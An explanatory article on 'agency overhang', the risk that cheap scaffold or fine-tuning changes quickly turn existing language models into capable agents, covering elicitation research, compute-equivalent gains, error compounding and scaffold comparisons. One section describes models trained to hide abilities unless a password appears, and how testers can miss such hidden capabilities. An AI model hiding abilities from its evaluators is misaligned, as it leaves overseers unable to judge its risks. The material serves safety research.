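# Agency overhang: how one design change could turn existing AI models and compute into capable agents

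## What an agency overhang is and where the idea came from

An agency overhang is a gap, which might close quickly, between what an AI model can do on short tasks and what it can do as an agent. Agency here means the ability to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human help, and it comes in degrees. The worry is that a model may already have most of the knowledge and skill a capable agent needs. One change in its design or training could then turn it into such an agent within weeks, sooner than the people who use and oversee it expect.

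The idea dates from the spring of 2023. That March, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. It answered 86.4% of the questions correctly in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the model's score on the semifinal exam of the US biology olympiad at the 99th percentile or above. About two weeks later Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small software company, posted Auto-GPT, a free program meant to let GPT-4 work through a whole project by itself. According to Fast Company, Richards wrote it after finding that existing models struggled with tasks that need long-term planning. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, described users who had set Auto-GPT and a simpler rival, BabyAGI, to find sales leads, research products and debug software. But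 Chatterjee reported in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that Auto-GPT often looped for long stretches and produced nothing.

A more careful trial later that year had similar results. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave these agents 12 practical tasks, and they finished only the easiest. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but failed when something went wrong. GPT-4 may have lacked just one component it needed to work as an agent, or agency may consist mostly of recovering from problems, an ability the exam scores barely measured.

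### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or word fragment at a time. Developers make one in two broad stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, they run the model over enormous quantities of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) explains that these later steps move a model from producing the most likely next word towards producing the most helpful one. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pre-training. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 did as well, on average, as the post-trained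 version on multiple-choice exam questions.

Both stages require compute, which means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model and, by extension, the hardware that does it.

A model on its own only produces text. To get an agent, a developer wraps the model in a scaffold (also called a harness), an ordinary program that feeds it prompts and carries out its actions. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested, the scaffold first sent the model a description of the goal and the available actions. The model could write out its reasoning before naming an action, such as running code or opening a web page. The scaffold carried out the action, added the result to the prompt and sent the longer prompt back. This loop continued until the agent declared the task finished or a stopping rule ended the run. The growing prompt held nearly all of the agent's memory, and in METR's simplest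 agent, the scaffold dropped the earliest actions once the prompt grew too long for the model. The basic design has changed little since. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still defines an agent as a language model plus a harness and scaffold that run it in a loop.

### From spare hardware to spare skill

In AI forecasting, "overhang" originally referred to computing hardware. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time someone writes it, cheap hardware is plentiful, and AIs could copy themselves across it until they outnumber people. The forecasting group AI Impacts later gave the standard definition in *Hardware overhang* (2018). An overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software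 arrives, so the first system is probably joined by many others almost at once. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time.

An early objection applies to every later version of the idea. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had suggested that a human-level AI able to read very fast could learn a huge amount from the internet in a short time. When an online reading group discussed that chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked how an AI could have reached human level without already having read most of the internet. The same question applied to cheap hardware, since a project that could gain from more of it would presumably have bought it already. Another participant replied that a system below some threshold might not be able to use the resource at all, but conceded that the threshold would then need explaining and the overhang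 would no longer explain anything by itself.

The objection about reading has held up well. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could run a project. By 2023, the models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge but had few means of acting on it. This stock of absorbed knowledge differs from the one Bostrom had in mind.

Money was another candidate for the unused resource. Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, defined an overhang as a period in which people could have built transformative AI for some time but nobody had realised it. Jones estimated that GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour to train. Research and capital budgets at Google, Amazon and Microsoft came, very roughly, to $100 billion a year, so a company could spend $1 billion on a version 100 times larger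 without much strain. Compute could also, in theory, become much cheaper. The $5 million figure implied a price of about $1,000 for a day of computing at one petaflop per second (a thousand trillion operations per second), while the best-value hardware then on sale implied a minimum of about $25. Jones doubted that anyone could reach that minimum in practice, but still expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger within months.

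They did not come, and nine months later, in the discussion under the same post, Jones called it "shrill" and granted that events had fallen well short of the fears it described. The budgets were as large as Jones had thought, but persuading the people who controlled them had turned out to be much harder than expected, so the spare capacity went unused.

By then the term had several meanings. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, uses it for cases where a new algorithm gets far more out of existing computers. *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) lists other definitions that researchers use and recommends that people either define the term whenever they use it or avoid it. In all these senses, some input has built up unused, and people could put it to use quickly once a missing piece arrives.

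### Ladish's argument

*The Agency Overhang*, a LessWrong post by Jeffrey Ladish (April 2023), located the overhang in the unused abilities of the models themselves. Ladish observed that language models were getting very good, and in some respects were already superhuman, at mental work that people can do quickly, but were still poor at complex plans with many steps. Ladish defined agency as the ability to generate and carry out such plans for specific ends, such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments. A system is "more agentic" when it can carry out more complex plans with more steps.

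Ladish's notion of agency is narrower than some others. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take agency to be a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which a program that books a single train ticket would have to some degree. Ladish uses the term for how long and complicated a plan a system can complete. This notion also presupposes that agency and intelligence can vary separately, since no gap could open between them if they always rose together. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, explicitly treat agency as independent of measures of intelligence.

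Ladish spoke of "some risk" that the gap would close quickly, which could mean anything from a sudden leap in the middle of a training run to a smoother development over weeks or months. He was alarmed partly because quick gains in ability are dangerous in general, and partly because people might underestimate how soon a model that had seemed harmless could learn to make and carry out plans.

Ladish named several ways developers might close the gap. They might keep training larger models on similar data, find new training methods, designs or kinds of data, or write better scaffolds. The central claim is that the danger comes from closing the gap, whichever way it happens. Scaffolds got most of the attention because people were trying them that month, and because three of their features affect how quickly the gap could close. Developers were writing them to work with any base model, so an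 improvement made for one model could be carried over to the next. Writing them takes little compute. And a model that is good at programming might one day improve its own scaffold, although Ladish thought this of little use in 2023, when models in scaffolds were far worse programmers than people. Scaffolds also complicate safety testing, because a company may find a new model harmless when testing it without a scaffold, and somebody else may then plug the same model into a strong one.

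Ladish's warning doesn't depend on how the gap closes, which makes it hard to dismiss but also makes his claim about speed hard to test. He gave reasons to expect the gap to close and to fear the result, but much less evidence that it would close quickly. His main evidence for speed was that GPT-4 seemed to have a lot of planning ability that nobody had trained it to use. This raises the reading group's earlier question of why, if an easy step would release that ability, no one had taken it. A fair answer in April 2023 was that GPT-4 was only a few weeks old and, as far as Ladish knew, no one had yet fine-tuned a language model to work inside a scaffold like Auto-GPT. That answer becomes less convincing with each year that well-funded companies spend trying.

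### Two neighbouring ideas

A variant from 2024, the planning overhang, leaves existing models as they are. If good forecasting and planning models already exist as tools when the first real agent appears, the agent can query them and need not be a good planner itself. Older accounts of AI risk expected the first goal-seeking agents to be weak planners with a poor grasp of the world, about as influential as an ordinary person of no great talent, which would have given people time to learn from them. With a planning overhang, that harmless period may never happen. On this view, even a tool that never acts on its own adds to the overhang, and so does some safety work, because later agents can also use the tools that researchers make more reliable.

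In 2026 "capability overhang" usually refers to slow adoption, an idea that shares little with agency overhang except the name. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said after that January's World Economic Forum in Davos that the phrase had kept coming up there. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing users on the same paid ChatGPT plan. It finds that the heaviest users, at the 95th percentile, drew on seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. Mollick's *The Overhang* (2026) similarly uses the term for the gap between what the models can do and what almost anyone does with them.

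The gap in this sense is a missing habit, skill or office reorganisation, and people can close it without any change to a model. The terms are easy to confuse, because OpenAI also uses the word "agency" when discussing this gap, to mean people's ability and incentive to put AI to work. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that people talk about such a gap to avoid admitting that the product does not yet clearly fit what customers want.

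### The claim in four links

Much of the gap that Ladish described has narrowed since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records substantial progress towards agents that carry out longer tasks more reliably and with less oversight, and by September 2026 Mollick judged that the newest models could reliably do weeks' worth of human work when somebody guided and equipped them properly. So there is now a record against which to check the idea. Four separate statements make up the full claim:

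1. The ability is already in the model.
2. One piece is missing.
3. That piece is cheap to add.
4. The result spreads fast, because the hardware to run it already exists.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. The ability itself may be missing, for example. An exam question takes about a minute, so a high score on thousands of them is weak evidence that a model can keep a project on course for a week. If GPT-4 lacked the skill of noticing and fixing its own mistakes, no scaffold could have brought it out. Developers would have had to train that skill from scratch, which would be ordinary progress rather than an overhang.

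There are other reasons to doubt that only one piece is missing. One commenter under Ladish's post expected Auto-GPT to plan very well, with some small refinements, once GPT-4 could take in a few times more text at once. But OpenAI had said that GPT-4 was not fully reliable, could take in only a limited amount of text, and did not learn from experience. These shortcomings may well need different fixes. If a capable agent needs all of those fixes and they arrive in different years, agency will increase in stages, even though each stage draws on abilities that already existed.

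Early evidence about the compute required suggested an agency overhang, but it was only a forecast. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the fine-tuning had some other purpose. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pre-training. If turning existing models into capable agents had required a training run as large as the original one, only a handful of companies could have paid for it, and it would have taken them months.

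The argument that agents would spread fast depends on models costing far more to train than to run. A commenter on Jones's post called this the "neural net overhang", since GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train and pennies to run. Whoever owns the hardware to train a model can therefore run a great many copies of it. This inference fails if an agent needs vastly more computation per task than a chatbot, or if the hardware is already busy with other work. There would then be only a few expensive agents at first, which is closer to the opposite case that AI Impacts describes.

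Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, and treats the four as independent, should give the whole chain only about 24%. The links are probably not independent, since a skill that is fully present is likely to be easier to release than one that is only partly present, and this raises the figure. Some danger remains even if one link fails. If only the hardware is lacking, capable agents could still appear suddenly, but in small numbers, and people would have some time to react before there were many.

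## How a model can have an ability that its results do not show

The claim of an agency overhang assumes that the model already has the ability. A test score can't settle whether it does, because it measures only how many answers were right. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of arithmetic problems, and then 80% after a change. The change may have unlocked an ability the model already had, as when two solved examples in the prompt show it what kind of answer is expected. It may have added an ability, as when the model learns new methods by training on a million new problems. Or it may have supplied the ability from outside, as when the model gets a calculator.

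The score rises by the same amount in each case, but the consequences differ. Unlocked ability is what Ladish had in mind. Anyone who finds the right prompt, or a cheap round of fine-tuning, could release it within days. Added ability requires data and compute, so it tends to arrive about as fast as developers pay for them. Supplied ability belongs to the whole system rather than to the model, but it can still arrive suddenly, since one new tool may work with every model that can operate it. Many real changes combine these types. A web browser, for instance, supplies facts but is little use to a model with no skill at searching.

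### What would tell them apart

One way to test whether a tool supplies an ability is to remove the tool and see whether the score falls back. A more demanding test is whether the model can learn to do without it. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) ran this second test in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, using a small model on competition mathematics. With a scaffold that had the model propose several solutions independently and then combine them in stages, it solved 43.6% of the problems using 85 model calls. They then trained the same model on transcripts of these runs to do everything in a single pass, and its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with a little over twice as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) closed the gap.

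The reason may be that a model can carry out every step of a search but not the whole search at once. Gai and colleagues prove a version of this for finding a route through a network. With a scaffold, an ordinary program keeps a list of the points already visited, and the model only has to answer whether two points are directly connected. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no model of the standard design with a fixed number of layers can solve every such problem by itself in one pass, even if it writes out a little reasoning first. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, longer written reasoning let a model match the scaffold. So a scaffold does some computation that the model, at that size and answering that briefly, could not have done.

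A scaffold can also contain its writer's understanding of the task. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compares scaffolds that stronger models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds it wrote for itself. The stronger models' scaffolds helped much more, and the largest gains came with scaffolds that had the task's structure built into their code. Scaffolds often combined several techniques, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. But it would be a mistake to credit all of the improvement to ability that GPT-5.4-mini already had.

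It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning unlocked an ability or added it, because either way the ability ends up inside the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. The model should absorb few bits if the training examples only have to show it which existing skill to use, and more if they have to teach it the skill.

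The measure counts the bits needed to encode each correct answer using the model's own predictions. An answer the model gave a 50% chance takes one bit, and an answer it gave a 25% chance takes two. The researcher adds up these bits over the first pass through the training data, counting each example before the model learns from it, and then subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. If four examples take 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model still needs 0.5 bits per example, the model has absorbed 6 − 2 = 4 bits. Most of that came from the first example, which suggests that the model already had the skill.

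*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models, on tasks from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reaches a similar result by limiting how many parameters training can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few parameters can store little of a new skill, so the model probably had most of it before the training.

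This is good evidence that latent capabilities exist and can be easy to release, but weaker evidence about agency, because these tasks are short. The measure can also mislead. A model that can produce the right answer may score zero because it writes a full sentence where the marking program accepts only a number. It learns the right format quickly, and the improvement then looks like the release of a deep ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

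### Why a failed attempt proves little

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the common methods into prompting a model, with or without a scaffold, and fine-tuning it for the particular ability. Either can fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows, such as a badly worded prompt or too few training examples. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with a latent ability can start with the same score as one that lacks the ability.

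In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested methods for bringing out hidden abilities. They trained models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Since they knew the ability was there, they could attribute any failure to the method. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model solved examples, or writing the start of its answer, worked fairly well. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, was ineffective, and a tester who had tried nothing else would have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent. This ranking may not apply to abilities that are merely dormant, since they may respond differently from ones that someone has deliberately locked. But Hofstätter and colleagues note that there are numerous cases of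 people eliciting latent capabilities from ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

Successful and failed attempts to bring out an ability therefore don't carry equal weight as evidence. If a single example brings out an ability, the model almost certainly had it already. If prompting fails, the model may still have the ability. Heavy fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, but success is then ambiguous because the training may have taught the skill. Nobody can completely rule out a hidden ability, but each serious attempt that fails makes it less likely to exist, provided the method is known to work on similar abilities.

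### Measuring a gain in training compute

To judge how much a cheap change improves a model, forecasters often use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Say a model trained with 10²² operations scores 40% on a test, and a better prompt raises that to 50%. If reaching 50% with the old prompt would have required a model trained with 5 × 10²² operations, the gain is 5.

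*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to the techniques of the time and sorted them into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type of enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
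| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
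| Choosing between solutions | A second model rates 100 attempts and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a model on its own programming solutions, after an automatic check | Over 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains they estimated were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. These figures omit labour, which could be substantial. One technique needed human judgements on 800,000 reasoning steps. The last column shows that even an inexpensive change can be expensive to run.

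Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for a small model that beat a larger one only because it had the enhancement. Toolformer, for example, was built on a model that took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³. On those tests, the enhancement therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it could use a translation system.

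Compute-equivalent gain does not distinguish between ability the model already had and ability that a tool supplied. Much of Toolformer's gain of 20 came from the calculator, which did the arithmetic. A well-chosen prompt gives the model only a hint, so a gain of 20 from a prompt would be far stronger evidence of latent capability.

The numbers have problems too. When Davidson and colleagues had no suitable pair of models to compare, they sometimes drew a line through very few data points. For the LATS agent on a question-answering test, they had only two, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they took the 15-point difference between the models' scores to reflect ten times more compute. LATS added 39 points, so the line implied a gain equivalent to about 400 times more compute, which they call very uncertain. Some of the larger models in their comparisons had been poorly trained for their size, which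 inflates the gain, and researchers tend to report the tests on which their new techniques do best. If more training barely helps on a test, almost any improvement there will look enormous. Gains from several techniques probably don't multiply either, since the techniques may all fix the same errors.

The measure often can't be applied to agents. A bare model can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of extra training would let it match the scaffolded version. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many scaffolds. Their review shows convincingly that models could be improved cheaply on particular tests in 2023, but it gives little indication of how much unused capacity for agency they had.

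Later estimates have fixed some of these faults. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating training compute to scores, and used it to estimate the gain from training models to reason at length before answering. The central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Part of this gain comes from the extra text these models write, so it too requires more compute for each answer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10.

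That second study also measured gains by direct experiment, but on a small version of GPT-2. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it studied, when projected to very large training runs, to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. A technique that helps little in a small experiment may therefore help much more in a large model.

### How a small gain can look like a leap

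A small improvement in a model can also greatly improve the agent built on it, even if the model had no hidden ability. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the task fail. The chance of success is then pⁿ. The agent succeeds half the time when n is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 if p is 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 would therefore add less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but the agent could complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

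The same arithmetic can explain why GPT-4 did well in exams and badly as an agent. If it had got each step of a project right as often as it answered MMLU questions correctly, 86.4% of the time, it would have had about an even chance of making a mistake within the first five steps. Exam questions are harder than most steps in a project, so the number is only illustrative. Still, a model can score well in exams and perform poorly as an agent even if it has no unused talent for planning.

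For small error rates, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. If developers reduce errors steadily, the length grows steadily too, so the formula alone does not make a sudden jump likely. A jump would require a sharp drop in the error rate, which could come from an unlocked skill, a better-trained model or a program that checks the work.

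All this assumes that each step is equally risky and that no mistake can be undone. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, checked a version of the first assumption against METR's tests of agents on software and research tasks. Ord measured a task's length by the time a person would need to do it, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

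The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) finds that across models the 80% length is a sixth to a quarter of the 50% length, a bigger gap than a constant failure rate would produce. Human results fit the model even less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

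In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data and found that, for every agent, the risk seemed to fall as the task went on. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Ord also warned that two curves that fit about equally well disagree by a factor of 20 on the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, a level of reliability that much useful work needs.

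A falling risk of failure suggests that agents become more reliable as they work on a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average success rate at ten minutes is 63%. Extrapolating from that at a constant rate gives 6% at an hour, but the true figure is 27%, because the easy tasks keep the average up even though no agent has become more reliable. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves can't rule out even a risk that rises during each task.

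Zhao also tested directly whether a step becomes harder when the task around it grows. A small reasoning model worked through chains of simple sums, each using the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. The effect appeared in all four of Zhao's experiments, across two models, and the longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of it. A model may therefore complete a step less reliably within a long project than when the step is tested on its own.

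Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that errors also mount because models can become less accurate as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

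Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the more the models made next. Very large models coped well with a long record if it was correct, but they still tended to repeat the pattern of errors when it was not. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most probable way will follow a series of wrong answers with another.

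Asking the models to check their answers only partly corrected the fault. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt, which a scaffold can do, reduced it without changing the model. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show it at all, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a related test, which asked for the whole sum in one reply, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet. If every step were equally likely to fail, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. The task is artificial, though, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

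The basic formula also ignores an agent's chances to notice and fix mistakes during real work. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, as if the agent made a tenth as many errors. Recovery is therefore a good candidate for the one missing piece in the overhang argument, and METR's agents lacked it in 2023. The older GPT-4 agent tended to repeat actions that didn't work, but by 2025 METR's transcripts of failed runs showed newer models adapting to mistakes much more often. It isn't possible to tell from the transcripts whether this was a new skill or one that older models already had but didn't use.

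## What changing the scaffold adds

Writing a better scaffold, the program around the model, is the cheapest to try of the ways Ladish listed to close the gap, because it leaves the model unchanged. If a model already has the abilities a capable agent needs, a better scaffold might be enough for it to use them. Researchers have tested this many times since 2023, with results ranging from no measurable gain to a nearly doubled score.

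### One cycle of the loop

When an agent is fixing a bug, the model might first reason that the fault is in the code that handles dates, then output a request to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs them and stores the error message, perhaps shortened, for the model to read in the next cycle.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, describes the loop as three procedures. C selects context for the model from the current state, U carries out the model's action and produces the next state, and T decides whether to stop. A test score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. Any of the procedures can keep the model from using an ability it has. C might leave out the one error message that mattered, U might reject a correct command because of its format, and T might end the run a step too soon.

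The simplest design, ReAct, repeats this cycle one action at a time. A planner-executor scaffold uses one call to the model to write a complete plan without tools, then gives the plan to a second call, with a fresh prompt, to carry out. METR's Triframe scaffold makes several calls at every step. One suggests a strategy, several others each propose an action, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated action. The same model can fill every role.

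Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were early planning scaffolds. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), they prompted GPT-4 to turn a goal into a to-do list and then work through the items one at a time. GPT-4 usually wrote a reasonable list and sometimes finished a few items. But it often failed to correct a small early mistake, and its work became more confused as it went on. One reviewer found that BabyAGI kept changing its first task instead of moving on to the second. By the end of 2023, most users had abandoned both programs.

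The scaffolds were part of the problem. METR (2024) later ran a version of Auto-GPT on GPT-4, and it did noticeably worse than a basic agent that could only run system commands and Python code. But the models were also part of the problem. According to Understanding AI, the software company StackBlitz tried in early 2024 to build a tool that would write whole apps from a prompt, but the models' code wasn't accurate enough. A new generation of models made the product possible in the middle of that year.

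### Where a better scaffold added little

The 2024 study also measured how much METR's own scaffolds had improved over about a year. METR tested increasingly elaborate scaffolds with the same version of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and estimation. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which could be due to chance. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 had added 26 points on the same tasks. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, since it had tried only some of the known techniques and couldn't fine-tune the model freely.

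Critics have often objected that METR's scaffolds are too crude, and that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on which the companies have spent far more effort, would reveal more of what the models can do. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing agents' time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed half the time, in these products and in its own scaffolds. It resampled the results many times to see how much of any difference could be due to chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Codex was weaker, but the difference was not statistically significant.

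One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that companies build these products for a person who checks in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, judged its solution poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. Lack of computation was probably not the cause, since quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a related model that might work better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large effect for a change of scaffold and some extra training.

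The difference between working with a person and working alone may also explain why many programmers find METR's result hard to believe. A 2026 LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that much of the improvement programmers saw between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. Someone from METR replied that it had tested both tools. The two sides may both be right, because a scaffold can make a programmer much faster without lengthening the tasks that the model can finish by itself. An agency overhang concerns the length of those tasks.

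Other comparisons also found small differences in success but large ones in running costs. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, ran two recent Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's success rate by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. With so few tasks, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size. The amount of text the models processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a new scaffold can make agents much cheaper to run even if it doesn't make them more capable. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, with either model. In one, runs tended to end in idle loops until time ran out, while in another the agents failed at checking their work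 or used up their allotted turns.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found little sign that longer tasks give a scaffold more scope to improve results in AI research and development projects. It ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in an open-source scaffold and in each developer's own product. The choice of scaffold changed a model's best score out of three attempts by at most 0.035. The largest change in the average of the three attempts was 0.055, for Kimi. In these tests, the scaffold mostly affected how consistently a model reached its best level.

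### Where it added a lot

At the start of 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using a deliberately simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor (Pimpale, Højmark et al., *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, 2025). With the best public scaffold known to use it, the model solved 62.2%. Some of the 29-point gap came from more computation, and some from knowledge of the test, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again. Because a person had written part of the method into the scaffold, the gap overstates what the model could have done unaided.

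A more surprising jump came in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, which compares agents under standard conditions, had reported a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The team checked the result and published it as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Correcting grading errors unrelated to the scaffold raised the score further, to 95%.

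| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.1, which suggests that the scaffold was holding it back. The team offered two possible explanations: CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones, or Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code. This is the closest case here to what Ladish feared, because on either explanation Opus 4.5 already had the ability when the team first tested it, and changing the scaffold was enough to reveal it.

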